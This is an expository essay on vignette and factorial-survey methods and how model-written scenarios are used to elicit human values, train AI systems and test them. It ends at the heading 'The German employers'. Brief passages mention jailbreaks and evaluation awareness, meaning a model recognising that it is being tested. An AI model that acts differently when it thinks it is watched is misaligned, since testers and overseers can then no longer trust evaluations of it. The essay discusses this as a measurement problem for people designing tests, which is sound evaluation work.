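# Vignette Research and the Design of Synthetic Scenarios for Eliciting Human Values

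## What vignettes are and why they are used to study values

In social research, a vignette is a short description of an invented person or situation that respondents judge or make a decision about. Sociologists, psychologists and health researchers have used vignettes for about fifty years to study how people weigh competing considerations, for instance when deciding how much public assistance a poor family should get. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act on the values people intend them to have, have since adopted the method. Language models now write thousands of these scenarios, which developers use to learn what people value, train AI systems on those values, and test the resulting systems.

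The simplest way to learn what people think of lying is to ask them, "Is lying wrong?" A vignette study would give them something like this instead:

> Maria's father is 81 and is recovering from heart surgery. He asks her whether his brother survived an operation. The brother died that morning. Maria tells her father that his brother is resting. How wrong was Maria's answer, from 1 (not wrong at all) to 7 (very wrong)?

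Anyone who answers the direct question has to imagine a lie. One respondent may think of a forged tax return and another of a surprise party, and the researcher cannot tell which. The vignette gives everyone the same lie. It also lets the researcher change one thing at a time, such as making the father 45 and healthy, or having Maria stand to inherit the brother's house. Each feature that varies is called an attribute, and each form it can take is an attribute level. Alexander and Becker argued in *The Use of Vignettes in Survey Research* (1978) that concrete descriptions yield more valid and more reliable measures of opinion than the abstract questions typical of surveys.

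Vignettes also help when people know what they are supposed to say. Steiner, Atzmüller and Su (2016), in *Designing Valid and Reliable Vignette Experiments for Survey Research*, wanted to know whether Austrians think women and men should earn the same for the same job. They expected that people asked directly would give the socially accepted answer. So they described individual employees, such as a 29-year-old architect with five years' experience, and asked respondents to state a fair income for each. Each respondent saw only men or only women, which made it very hard to guess that the study was about gender.

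Because a vignette is concrete, it covers only a narrow case. Someone who rates Maria's answer is judging one well-meant lie to one sick man, so a researcher needs many vignettes before concluding anything about lying in general.

### Where the method came from

The survey tradition goes back to the American sociologist Peter Rossi. Jasso (2020), in *Factorial survey*, traces it to comments by Rossi's dissertation adviser, Paul Lazarsfeld, about showing respondents descriptions of fictitious families with varying characteristics. Rossi later combined that idea with the factorial experiment, in which the experimenter varies several factors at once, to create the factorial survey. In a factorial survey, researchers vary the attributes of the vignettes at random or by an experimental plan so that they can estimate each attribute's effect. Jasso describes the goal as uncovering "equations-inside-the-head",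 the unspoken rules by which a person turns facts about a family or a worker into a judgment.

Some writers date the method to a 1974 article by Rossi and colleagues, while Wallander (2025), in *Making statistics meaningful*, puts its introduction in the late 1970s. By 1982 there was enough work to fill a book, *Measuring social judgements* (Rossi and Nock, 1982), with chapters on household social standing, child abuse, prison reform and distributive justice. In 1986, at Rossi's urging, the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, added vignettes on welfare. Smith (1986), in *A Study of Non-Response and Negative Values on the Factorial Vignettes*, explains that each respondent read about seven young families and three elderly women and marked what weekly income each household should have. The young families' ten attributes allowed 270,000 combinations. In nearly all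 of this early work, respondents judged what was fair, serious or deserved in other people's circumstances rather than predicting their own conduct.

Moral dilemmas have a separate history. In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot described the driver of a runaway tram who can steer away from five workers on one track only by killing one worker on another. Foot used the case to test a moral principle, not to survey people. If the principle gives a verdict that a careful reader cannot accept, that counts against it. In psychology, Lawrence Kohlberg had begun interviewing boys about dilemmas in the 1950s. The most famous is that of Heinz, whose dying wife needs a drug that he cannot afford but could steal. Kohlberg scored the boys' reasons rather than their choices. Later psychologists used Foot's tram case and its many variants in experiments.

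The two traditions place different weight on realism. Someone who builds a dilemma will accept an outlandish story to get a clear conflict between two principles, while Rossi wanted fictitious people who resembled real ones. Model-written scenarios for alignment research often take the dilemma's form. Every item in *Geometry of Values* (2026), for example, is a story in which someone must choose between two options, each supported by a single value, such as honesty for one and respect for another person's autonomy for the other. That form is convenient for scoring, but it leaves out the many ordinary situations that involve only one value or more than two.

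### Judgment, intention and behaviour

The kind of evidence a vignette provides depends first on the question that follows it. "How wrong was Maria's answer?" elicits a judgment about what is right, while "What would you have told him?" elicits an intention. A researcher who then concludes that a certain share of people really do hide deaths from sick parents is predicting behaviour. That prediction is the researcher's own inference, because no wording of the question measures behaviour directly.

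What people think is right, what they expect to do and what they actually do can differ, even when they answer honestly. A respondent may think it wrong to lie at a bedside, expect to lie anyway, and then tell the truth. *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior* (Forster and Neugebauer, 2024) gives the usual explanation, which draws on the theory of planned behaviour, a psychological account of action. Intentions are the best available predictor of what people do, but people often lack control over the situation or cannot foresee how they will act in it. Real decisions also have consequences that ticking a box does not. The difference between what people say they would do in a described situation and what they do in a similar real one is called the hypothetical gap, and researchers have measured it for several kinds of decision.

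Respondents' factual beliefs can also influence their answers. Jasso (2006), in *Factorial Survey Methods for Studying Beliefs and Judgments*, separates beliefs about how things are from judgments about how they ought to be. Steiner and colleagues applied this distinction by asking respondents for both the fair income of each employee and the income they thought such a person actually gets. Without the second question, a researcher could easily mistake respondents' resignation about the labour market for approval of it.

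The best count of how often researchers use vignettes to study behaviour comes from *The Past, Present and Future of Factorial Survey Experiments* (Treischl and Wolbring, 2022), published in the special issue *Vignette Analysis* (edited by Verneuer-Emre, Eifler and Dülmer, 2022). Treischl and Wolbring gathered 441 publications from 1982 to 2018 and recorded whether respondents made a hypothetical judgment, such as whether someone's earnings were fair, or stated an intention, such as what they would pay for a service. On average, about 45 percent of the studies in each period dealt with intentions, and their number grew most strongly after 2010. Typical subjects were hiring, moving house and medical treatment.

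Forster and Neugebauer cite the same figure as the share of studies that "aimed to approximate actual behavior", and they point out that researchers first developed the method to measure attitudes and normative judgments. Their wording goes slightly further than the coding did, since saying what one intends to do is different from doing it. Their reading is still fair, because Treischl and Wolbring themselves describe these studies as focusing on behaviour as an outcome, and few people would care which applicant an employer would invite in a survey if it had no bearing on which applicants employers actually invite. The count covers only English-language journal articles with written vignettes, and it leaves out conjoint designs, which are closely related to factorial surveys but show the attributes in a table. Within those limits, close to half of the studies use a method developed for measuring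 judgments to study behaviour. Treischl and Wolbring add that nobody has yet worked out a theory of when it is safe to do so.

### Reliability and validity

Researchers have a standard vocabulary for the ways in which a vignette study can go wrong.

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. Wallander had students rate the severity of alcohol or drug use in 100 vignettes on a scale from 1 to 7. One vignette describes Peter, a 42-year-old teacher and single parent who has several times become confused after smoking cannabis. If a student rated Peter's use 6 before lunch and 3 after it, with no new information and no change of mind, those ratings would be unreliable evidence even of that student's own opinions.

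Construct validity means that the answers measure what the researcher intended to measure. The welfare vignettes in the General Social Survey are an example of how this can fail. Smith reports that during the pretests, many respondents marked an income lower than the one the family already had. Some wanted to punish families they thought undeserving, but the most common cause was a misunderstanding. People marked how much assistance the family should get from the government, not what its total income should be afterwards. Such answers could be perfectly reliable, with the same person giving the same number every time, and still answer a different question from the one the researchers intended. The survey team responded by adding a worked example that taught people how to fill in the chart.

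Internal validity concerns whether the attribute the researcher varied caused the differences in answers. Random assignment of attributes is the main safeguard, but it can only separate the effects of attributes that vary independently. Steiner and colleagues gave each of their nine occupations its own surname, and noticed only after the fieldwork that name and occupation always changed together. If respondents had granted the architect a higher income, the cause could in principle have been the profession or something about the name Lang. The researchers judged this risk negligible, probably rightly, because the names had no connection with the jobs.

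External validity is whether a result holds beyond the study, for other people, other situations and other ways of putting the question. A random sample of Austrians lets a researcher generalise to Austrians, but not to occupations outside the three industries that Steiner and colleagues chose, or to wages in another country. Many studies lack a sound basis for generalising even to other people, since 53 percent of those in Treischl and Wolbring's review used non-random samples, mostly convenience samples and often students.

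Predicting behaviour from stated intentions is a demanding case of external validity. Economists call the check on it criterion validity, which *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) describes as agreement between the answers and some measure closer to the truth, such as real payments. A record of real decisions used as that measure is a behavioural benchmark.

*Measuring the Machine* (2026), a study of how to test the values of language models, treats validity as a cumulative argument from several kinds of evidence. This is better than treating these terms as a checklist, because a set of scenarios can support some conclusions and not others. Which conclusions matter depends on what the scenarios are for.

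### Three uses in AI alignment

A developer who wants an AI assistant to handle cases like Maria's might begin by asking members of the public what the assistant should do in such scenarios. The most important requirements at this stage are construct validity and a sample that represents the people whose values the system is meant to follow. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) checks construct validity by giving 65 Vietnamese respondents both direct questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values, and matching forced-choice scenarios, then comparing their answers. The hypothetical gap is less of a problem here because the developer needs people's judgments rather than a record of their conduct. People who think lying is wrong but lie fairly often, for example, may reasonably want an assistant that does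 not lie.

In training, scenarios are used to teach a model rather than to measure anyone's opinion. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) describes a procedure in which a language model invents scenarios that challenge each principle on a list, then drafts conversations in which a user brings a difficult problem to an AI assistant that responds well. The researchers hoped that a model trained on these conversations would also resist jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to trick a model into complying with harmful requests and look nothing like requests for advice. This use requires external validity across situations, meaning that the lesson must carry over from the scenarios to cases unlike them. Realism is valuable only to the extent that it helps with this. The example responses must also be good, since training will reproduce their mistakes too. If the whole set shares a quirk, such as the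 honest option always being longer, the model may learn that quirk instead of the intended lesson.

Testing models with vignettes comes closest to the use that troubles survey researchers. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) trained a model towards a constitution, a written statement of the values it should have, and then used its choices in AIRiskDilemmas, a collection of two-choice moral dilemmas, to infer how it ranks 16 values. The training had not targeted the scenarios or values in the test. This separation guards against a model that has merely learned the test material, but it does not establish whether the choices predict conduct. A developer about to give a model access to email and a bank account needs to know what the model will do, and a sound judgment about somebody else in a story is weak evidence of that.

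Tests therefore need criterion validity above all. Alexander and Kling, who apply the economists' concepts to language models, ask whether what a model says matches what it does. They add the difficulty of evaluation awareness, meaning that a model may recognize, whether or not it says so, that it is probably being tested. Human surveys have a similar problem, since answers may depend on whether respondents believe the survey will have consequences. Consistency across many scenarios would not settle whether a model's answers match its actions, because according to Alexander and Kling, such tests show that the answers are coherent, not that they are correct.

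## How a factorial survey is designed and analysed

Before comparing vignette answers with conduct, a researcher has to know which features of the vignettes produced the answers. Factorial surveys separate those features by design, and an invented case, the disclosure example, shows how. Daniel is off work because he is ill. Someone asks his company's AI assistant whether he is ill, and the company wants to know when people think the assistant should tell. Four attributes vary:

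| Attribute | Levels |
|---|---|
| Who asks | his manager; a colleague; a customer |
| Why | to reschedule a meeting; to decide whether to send flowers; no reason given |
| Risk to others | low (Daniel works from home); high (he shared an office with six people until yesterday) |
| Daniel's consent | he has agreed that the assistant may tell people; he has asked it not to |

One of the resulting vignettes reads:

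> Daniel is away from work because he is ill. He shared an office with six people until yesterday. He has asked the company's AI assistant not to tell anyone why he is away. A customer asks the assistant whether Daniel is ill, because she needs to reschedule a meeting with him. On a scale from 0 (certainly not) to 100 (certainly), should the assistant tell her that he is?

In *An Introduction to Factorial Survey Experiments (FSE), Part II*, Gutfleisch recommends an 11-point scale and five to nine attributes. Using four attributes and a scale of 0 to 100 keeps the arithmetic simple.

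### From the universe to the questionnaire

Combining the levels of all the attributes in every possible way gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 vignettes, which survey researchers call the vignette universe. The attributes are uncorrelated, or orthogonal. Customers ask about a high-risk Daniel as often as managers do, so a difference between responses to high and low risk cannot be due to whether a customer or a manager is asking. The universe also has level balance: each level of an attribute appears equally often, which makes the estimates as precise as possible.

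Impossible combinations can spoil this. Suppose the first draft of the reasons had included "to arrange cover for his shifts". A manager or a colleague might ask for that reason, but a customer would not, so four of the 36 vignettes would make no sense. Deleting them would leave 32 in which customers never ask about cover, and the features "customer" and "cover" would then correlate at −0.33. Gutfleisch advises going back to the attributes to see whether such cases are avoidable. Here, replacing the reason with "to reschedule a meeting", which anyone might need to do, makes all 36 vignettes usable.

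Thirty-six vignettes are too many for one person, and Gutfleisch puts the limit at ten. The letters in this table divide the universe into six sets of six:

| Who asks, and why | Low risk, agreed | Low risk, refused | High risk, agreed | High risk, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager, meeting | E | B | C | F |
| Manager, flowers | F | C | A | D |
| Manager, no reason | D | A | B | E |
| Colleague, meeting | A | F | D | B |
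| Colleague, flowers | B | D | E | C |
| Colleague, no reason | C | E | F | A |
| Customer, meeting | C | D | E | A |
| Customer, flowers | A | E | F | B |
| Customer, no reason | B | F | D | C |

Every set contains each asker twice, each reason twice, and each level of risk and of consent three times. The balance is imperfect because six vignettes cannot be divided equally among the four combinations of risk and consent. High risk is paired with refusal slightly more often than with agreement in sets A, B and C, and slightly less often in D, E and F, so the imbalance cancels across the whole survey.

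Dividing a vignette universe into sets always loses some information. Steiner and colleagues split their 162 fictitious employees into 18 sets of nine. They accepted that they could not fully separate some three-way interactions, in which the effect of one attribute depends on two others, from differences between the sets. With fewer than nine vignettes per set, they would also have lost some two-way interactions, several of which they expected to matter.

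Each respondent then receives one randomly drawn set, with its six vignettes in random order. Random assignment makes answers comparable across sets. Without it, set A might go mostly to people who are unusually protective of privacy. Kleinewiese (2022), in *New Methodical Findings on D-Efficient Factorial Survey Designs*, repeats a common rule that at least five people should rate each vignette. With only one rating, the vignette's effect can't be separated from that person's temperament. The disclosure example would therefore need at least 30 respondents. With 300, each vignette would get 50 ratings, for a total of 1,800.

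### Sampling from a larger universe

Many universes are far bigger. Gutfleisch mentions a study of unemployed people's willingness to accept job offers. It had seven attributes with three levels each and one with five, which makes 10,935 possible vignettes. The researcher then has to choose which ones to use.

Drawing vignettes at random is easy, but a random sample will contain chance correlations between attributes, or between one attribute and the interaction of two others. According to *Experimental Vignette Studies in Survey Research*, analysts who draw at random therefore rely heavily on the assumption that attributes do not interact.

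A fractional factorial design instead selects the vignettes by a rule. For example, three attributes with two levels each (high or low risk, agreement or refusal, and a senior or junior asker) make eight vignettes. One rule keeps only the four in which either one or all three of "high risk", "agreement" and "senior asker" are true. Each attribute is still balanced and uncorrelated with each of the other two. But in these four vignettes, high risk occurs exactly when agreement and a senior asker are both present or both absent. If respondents rate the high-risk cases higher, the cause may be the risk itself or the way agreement and seniority combine. Statisticians call these two effects aliased, and adding more respondents cannot separate them.

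A design's resolution describes how much aliasing it has. In a resolution III design, like this one, the effects of single attributes are aliased with two-way interactions. In resolution IV, they are not, but two-way interactions may still be aliased with each other. Resolution V removes that aliasing too. Fractional designs become hard to find when attributes have different numbers of levels. Dülmer (2015) points out that with a mixture of two, three and five levels, there is often no suitable fraction of a reasonable size.

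D-efficient designs relax the requirement of zero correlation. A computer program searches for the subset of vignettes that comes closest to being uncorrelated and balanced, and gives it a score from 0 to 100:

D-efficiency = 100 × |X′X|^(1/p) / n

Here X is the table of coded attributes with one row per vignette, n is the number of vignettes, and p is the number of quantities to estimate. The determinant |X′X| shrinks when the columns of X are correlated or unbalanced. A full universe scores 100, and Gutfleisch recommends designs that score above 90. The 32 vignettes left after deleting those in which a customer asks about shift cover score about 97 when the model contains no interactions, so they would have been usable by that standard.

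A high efficiency score does not protect against interactions that the researcher left out of X. Kleinewiese found that designs made with a popular set of SAS programs and labelled "resolution IV" did not have the aliasing that the textbook definition implies, and recommends resolution V where possible. At low resolution, a design chosen for efficiency can be less valid than a random sample. Treischl and Wolbring found that most published studies use up-to-date statistical analysis, but fewer use these more careful ways of sampling from a large universe of vignettes.

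### The regression

To analyse the ratings, the researcher turns each attribute level into a variable that equals 1 when the level is present and 0 otherwise. One level of each attribute serves as the reference and has no variable. In the disclosure example, let the reference be a manager who wants to reschedule a meeting, with low risk and consent refused. The rating that respondent i gives to vignette text j is then:

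rating_ij = b0 + b1·colleague_j + b2·customer_j + b3·flowers_j + b4·noreason_j + b5·risk_j + b6·consent_j + b7·(risk_j × consent_j) + u_i + w_j + e_ij

The constant b0 is the expected rating of the reference vignette, and u_i is how much higher or lower than average respondent i tends to rate vignettes. w_j is how far the ratings of text j depart from what its attributes predict, perhaps because of an awkward phrase, and e_ij is whatever remains. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses a model with this structure for a survey of 132 people about 20 moral scenarios, with one term for each participant's general leanings and one for each dilemma's difficulty.

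Suppose the estimates are b0 = 20, b5 = 18, b6 = 45 and b7 = −16. The expected ratings for the manager who wants to reschedule are:

| | Consent refused | Consent given |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 20 | 65 |
| High risk | 38 | 67 |

High risk adds 18 points when Daniel has refused consent, but only 18 − 16 = 2 when he has agreed. The two factors interact because, once he has agreed, people already think the assistant may tell, and the risk gives them little further reason to think so.

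The coefficient b5 is easy to misread, because in this model 18 is the effect of risk among refusals only. Averaged over equal numbers of refusals and agreements, the effect of risk is (18 + 2) / 2 = 10 points. Coding the two levels as −½ and +½ instead of 0 and 1 makes the risk coefficient equal to 10. Steiner and colleagues centred their codes in a similar way, because with 0 and 1 their division into sets would have mixed the attributes' own effects with higher-order interactions.

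Gutfleisch's *An Introduction to Factorial Survey Experiments (FSE), Part III* analyses a real survey with almost the same design, in which recruiters in Luxembourg rated fictitious job applicants from 0 to 10. Its universe also had 36 vignettes in six sets of six. Among 50 recruiters in catering, a year of unemployment at the time of application lowered the rating by 1.8 points compared with no unemployment, and being a woman raised it by 0.5 points.

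Gutfleisch fits the data in two ways and concludes that the results hardly differ. The coefficients are identical, but the standard error for current unemployment is 0.218 in a model with a term like u_i and 0.357 in an ordinary regression that allows more generally for one recruiter's ratings to be related. The most likely explanation is that some recruiters hold unemployment against an applicant much more than others do, whereas u_i only captures how generous each recruiter is overall. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, describe models that also let the effect of an attribute vary from person to person. The disclosure model should include such a term too if people differ in how much weight they give to risk.

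### When the scenarios are written freely

Now suppose the company skips the grid and asks a language model for 200 high-risk and 200 low-risk stories about an assistant and an absent employee. A story about risk needs somebody to be at risk, and a colleague having chemotherapy makes a better story than a healthy one. Say that a vulnerable person appears in 80 percent of the high-risk stories and 20 percent of the low-risk ones. Suppose also that high risk truly adds 10 points to the rating and a vulnerable person adds 20. The high-risk stories will average 10 + 20 × 0.8 = 26 points above the baseline, and the low-risk stories 20 × 0.2 = 4 points. The apparent effect of risk is:

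26 − 4 = 10 + 20 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 22 points

This is more than double the true effect. Generating 40,000 stories would not help, because the estimate would settle ever more precisely on 22.

A researcher who notices the pattern can fix it most easily by keeping vulnerable people out of all the stories. Making vulnerability a fifth attribute doubles the universe to 72 vignettes, but it also lets the researcher measure how much vulnerability matters. A third option is to label the existing stories by whether they include a vulnerable person and add the label to the regression. This works because stories with and without vulnerable people occur at both levels of risk. But risk and vulnerability have a correlation of 0.6, so the researcher needs about 56 percent more stories to estimate the effect of risk as precisely as if the two were uncorrelated.

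All of these remedies require someone to identify the feature first. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) had an unusual advantage in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* because voters in the Swiss citizenship referendums they studied received a leaflet describing each applicant. The researchers could therefore include everything on the leaflet in the regression. Freely written stories have no such list of features, and readers may also fill in details that the text leaves out.

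Vignettes written by people have the same problem. In *Stimulus Plots*, Simonsohn (2025) reanalysed a study that used 20 pairs of vignettes to test whether people find it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret when that person acted intentionally. On average they did, but nearly half the pairs showed no such effect. The largest effect came from a pair about a man who cut himself, either deliberately because of emotional pain or by accident while chopping vegetables. Simonsohn suspects that respondents wanted to get him help rather than expose a wrongdoer. The smallest effect, which ran the other way, came from a pair in which a woman did something that was hardly a transgression: she kept opera tickets secret from her husband, either to surprise him or because she forgot to mention them.

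Telling the language model to avoid such features is sensible but does not guarantee that it will. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a set of short moral vignettes that a model extended under instructions to exclude confounding dimensions. Experts reviewed every item for clarity and correct labelling. In one original vignette about emotional harm, a boy chuckles at an amputee on the subway. In a generated one, a teenager laughs at a person who fumbles with their groceries. A reviewer would rightly approve both as clear cases of mockery, but only the first victim has a disability. This pair alone does not show a shift across the whole set. Detecting one would require comparing features across many items, which item-by-item review does not do.

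### Scenarios are themselves a sample

Even without a lopsided feature, any set of scenarios is only one of many that the researcher could have used. Psychologists routinely treat participants as a sample from a larger population, and Judd and colleagues argue that they should usually treat materials the same way. A researcher who tests memory with a list of words, or shows people a set of faces, wants conclusions about words or faces in general. Judd and colleagues had already shown in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) that analyses which ignore variation between materials can be badly biased. They usually produce too many false positives, effects that look statistically significant but disappear when someone repeats the study with new materials.

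Suppose a researcher writes ten high-risk and ten low-risk stories about Daniel, all different. Differences between the stories other than risk move their average ratings up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. Even with unlimited respondents, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is √(100/10 + 100/10), or about 4.5 points. An estimated risk effect of 10 points would then have a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 to 19. The researcher can narrow this interval by writing more stories, or by writing each story in both a high-risk and a low-risk version, so that the effects of whatever the two versions share cancel out. With paired versions, the remaining uncertainty comes from risk mattering more in some stories than in others.

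Simonsohn disagrees with much of this approach. He argues that researchers do not draw their scenarios at random from any population, so analysing them as a random sample addresses the wrong question. He prefers five to ten scenarios, chosen to rule out other explanations, and a plot of the result for each one.

For generated scenarios, the sampling view is more defensible than Simonsohn allows, because the population is fairly well defined as everything that this model would write from these instructions. But his objection exposes a limit when the whole population shares a bias. If the model puts vulnerable people into most high-risk stories, it will do so in the next thousand as well, and a regression with a random term for each text will treat that pattern as part of the effect of risk. The random term accounts for chance peculiarities of particular texts, and only a search for confounds,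 such as Simonsohn's comparison of individual results, can reveal the shared bias.

### How many independent scenarios a set is worth

Language models often write scenarios in families. A developer supplies a seed, which may be a setting, a rule, a pair of values or a real case, and asks for twenty scenarios based on it. Scenarios from the same seed tend to get similar answers, so the twentieth adds less information than the first. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies a standard correction from survey sampling, the design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced for people interviewed in groups. If n items come in groups of m, and r is the correlation between answers within a group, the effective sample size is:

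n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Take 400 items from 20 seeds, so that m = 20, with a within-seed correlation of 0.2. The divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, and the 400 items are worth about 83 independent ones. At the same correlation, other ways of spending the effort compare as follows:

| Seeds | Items per seed | Total items | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 83 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 96 |
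| 80 | 5 | 400 | 222 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 400 |

With 20 seeds the effective size can never exceed 20 / 0.2 = 100, however many items the model writes.

The difference matters in safety testing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a model responds harmfully to 1 percent of prompts, a tester needs 299 approximately independent prompts to keep the chance of seeing no harmful responses below 5 percent. With 400 independent prompts that chance is about 2 percent, and with 83 it is about 43 percent. A tester who treats 400 related prompts as independent could therefore greatly underestimate the chance of missing the harmful behaviour.

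Correlations this strong do occur in practice. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) compared standard errors with and without adjusting for clustering on tests that ask several questions about the same passage. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the adjustment raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34, so the test was only about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. On another reading test, RACE-H, the increase was just 10 percent, so r has to be estimated from the data rather than taken from a rule of thumb. Miller also warns against counting repeated answers to the same question as separate observations. If a tester asks a model each question ten times, the ten scores should be averaged into one observation.

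Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few clusters. *GYROval* gives about 50 as the usual minimum. With 11 to 20 clusters, a test that should produce false positives 5 percent of the time produces them 8 to 12 percent of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several ways of calculating intervals for clustered questions, and only a Bayesian model that represents the clusters explicitly had the right coverage at every sample size. A developer with 20 seeds should use such a model or, better, find more seeds.

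The formula applies to overall rates, such as the share of scenarios in which people want the assistant to disclose. Attribute effects can be estimated much more precisely. If each of the 20 seeds yields ten high-risk and ten low-risk scenarios, matched on everything else, a seed that makes people generally more willing to disclose raises both groups equally and drops out of the comparison. The same 400 scenarios might then give a quite precise estimate of the effect of risk but only a rough estimate of the overall rate. If each seed instead yields only high-risk or only low-risk scenarios, this advantage disappears, because the comparison is then between two groups of ten seeds.

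## Field studies that compare vignette answers with real decisions

A well-designed survey can estimate attribute effects and overall rates precisely even if neither matches what people do outside the survey. Checking the match requires a behavioural benchmark. Good benchmarks are rare because researchers seldom know everything a real decision-maker knew, and seldom get to put the same choice to the same kind of people in a questionnaire. Two studies overcame most of these difficulties and reached nearly opposite conclusions. One examined Swiss voters deciding who should become a citizen, and the other examined German employers deciding whom to interview.

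### The Swiss citizenship votes

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities decided immigrants' citizenship applications by referendum, with a leaflet about each applicant and a secret ballot. In 2014, Hainmueller and colleagues drew a random sample of 1,979 citizens from the same municipalities and had them decide on invented applicants online. The applicants varied in the seven attributes the leaflets had covered: sex, country of origin, age, years in Switzerland, education, language skills and integration. To approximate the real voters, the researchers analysed only respondents aged 30 or over who said they had voted in such referendums.

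In the real votes, country of origin mattered far more than anything else. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were rejected 15 to 19 percentage points more often than otherwise similar applicants from the Netherlands. High education lowered the rejection rate by about 3 points, while sex, age and years in the country made almost no difference. The main test for the survey was therefore whether it would reproduce the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants.

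The researchers randomly assigned each respondent to one of five designs. The single vignette described one applicant in a paragraph, much as the leaflets had done. The paired vignette showed two such paragraphs, one below the other, and asked for a decision on each applicant. The single conjoint showed one applicant in a table, and the paired conjoint showed two side by side. The fifth design was a paired conjoint with forced choice, in which respondents had to pick one of the two applicants. The researchers later repeated the forced-choice design with students and staff at a university in Zurich.

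| Design | Average error (points) | Largest error (points) | Correlation with benchmark predictions | Accepted every applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired conjoint | 2 | 9 | 0.75 | 56% |
| Paired vignette | 3 | 15 | 0.49 | 63% |
| Paired conjoint, forced choice | 4 | 21 | 0.58 | not possible |
| Single vignette | 4 | 17 | 0.44 | 72% |
| Single conjoint | 5 | 19 | 0.49 | 70% |
| Forced choice, university sample | 7 | 28 | 0.23 | not possible |

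The errors are differences between the survey and the real votes across 21 attribute effects. To calculate the correlation, the researchers used each survey's results to predict how often voters would reject each real applicant, then compared those predictions with ones based on the real votes.

The paired conjoint reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants almost exactly. Country of origin had no statistically detectable effect in the single vignette, which looked most like the real leaflet.

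The average errors understate this failure. Four of the 21 effects are those for Turkey, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and the former Yugoslavia, and most of the others are close to zero. A survey that found no effect for any attribute would miss those four by 15 to 19 points each. Those misses alone would give it an average error of about 3 points over all 21 effects, compared with 4 points for the single vignette. For the same reason, the paired conjoint's largest error and its correlation are better evidence that it worked than its average error of 2 points.

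The university sample matched the referendums worst. It showed no penalty for Turkish or Yugoslav applicants, but penalties of 10 points for Germans and 8 for Austrians, compared with the Dutch. These respondents answered the same questions as the main forced-choice group, so the difference must lie in who they were. Their answers may have fairly reflected opinion at a university in Zurich, but a different population voted in the referendums.

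### Why pairs worked better

Hainmueller and colleagues think the paired designs did better because they reduced satisficing, or giving an easy, acceptable answer instead of weighing the information. In this survey, the easiest answer was to accept everyone. Respondents who did so treated Turkish and Dutch applicants alike, which pulled the estimated effect of origin towards zero. In the single vignette, 72 percent of respondents accepted every applicant, compared with 56 percent in the paired conjoint. Some of them may sincerely have wanted every applicant to become Swiss, but random assignment should have spread such people evenly across the designs.

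Blanket acceptance probably explains only part of the difference between the single vignette and the paired conjoint. If 72 percent of respondents accept everyone in the single vignette, origin can affect the decisions of only the other 28 percent, compared with 44 percent in the paired conjoint. If these remaining respondents penalised Turkish applicants equally in both designs, the single vignette would show roughly 28/44, or 64 percent, of the paired conjoint's penalty, which is about 11 points instead of 17. But the researchers could not detect any penalty in the single vignette. Respondents who saw two applicants may also have felt freer to reject one after accepting the other.

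The evidence that pairs make people pay more attention is weaker than it first appears. Every respondent completed ten tasks, so those in the paired designs judged twenty applicants and those in the single designs judged ten. With twice as many chances to reject somebody, fewer people would accept everyone even if nobody read more carefully. The researchers also point out that people in the paired designs spent about 60 percent more time on the tasks. That is about 20 percent less time per applicant. They acknowledge that they did not design the study to settle why the formats differed. The case for showing pairs rests on the better match with the real votes, whatever the reason.

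### Right about effects, wrong about rates

Even the paired conjoint predicted far too few rejections overall. It estimated that voters would reject about 21 percent of the actual applicants, but they rejected 37 percent in the referendums. The forced-choice design came closer, but only because choosing one applicant from each pair fixes the rejection rate at 50 percent.

A survey can measure effects correctly even when its rejection rates are wrong, if respondents are more lenient than real voters by the same amount towards every applicant. Suppose 30 percent of real voters would reject a Dutch applicant and 47 percent would reject an otherwise identical Turkish applicant. If survey respondents are 16 points more lenient to both, they will reject 14 and 31 percent. Both rates are wrong, but the difference is still 17 points. The estimated effect is wrong only when the leniency is unequal,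 for instance because respondents hide their reluctance to accept Turkish applicants but feel no need to do so for Dutch ones.

A researcher who used the disclosure example to predict how office staff behave could make the same kind of mistake. The researcher might be right that Daniel's consent matters more to staff than the risk to others, but badly misjudge how often staff reveal that a colleague is ill.

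Petzold and Wolbring, in *What Can We Learn From Factorial Surveys About Human Behavior?*, found a similar pattern in a decision with much lower stakes. They randomly split 280 University of Mannheim students into two groups. One group received an email, apparently sent to them by mistake, telling someone else that he had won a scholarship and had a month to accept it. The other group saw a screenshot of the email and rated how likely they would be to tell the sender about the mistake. The scholarship was worth either €897 or €100 a month, and the winner's name was either German or Arabic.

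In the survey, 66.5 percent of answers were at the top of the scale, meaning that the student would definitely reply, but only 37.9 percent of those who received the email did. Spam filters may explain some of this gap of nearly 30 percentage points, but probably not all of it. The larger scholarship raised both stated intentions in the survey and actual replies in the field, so the direction of the effect was the same. Its size is hard to compare, because replies rose by about 20 percentage points, while stated intentions rose by only 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 10 on which the average was already 8.9.

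Petzold and Wolbring also count the winner's name as a match, because it had no significant effect in either group. This is weak evidence for a match, because the field group had only 140 people and the study could have missed serious discrimination. In that group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of an Arabic name runs from a reply rate about 22 percentage points lower to one about 13 points higher.

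### The German employers

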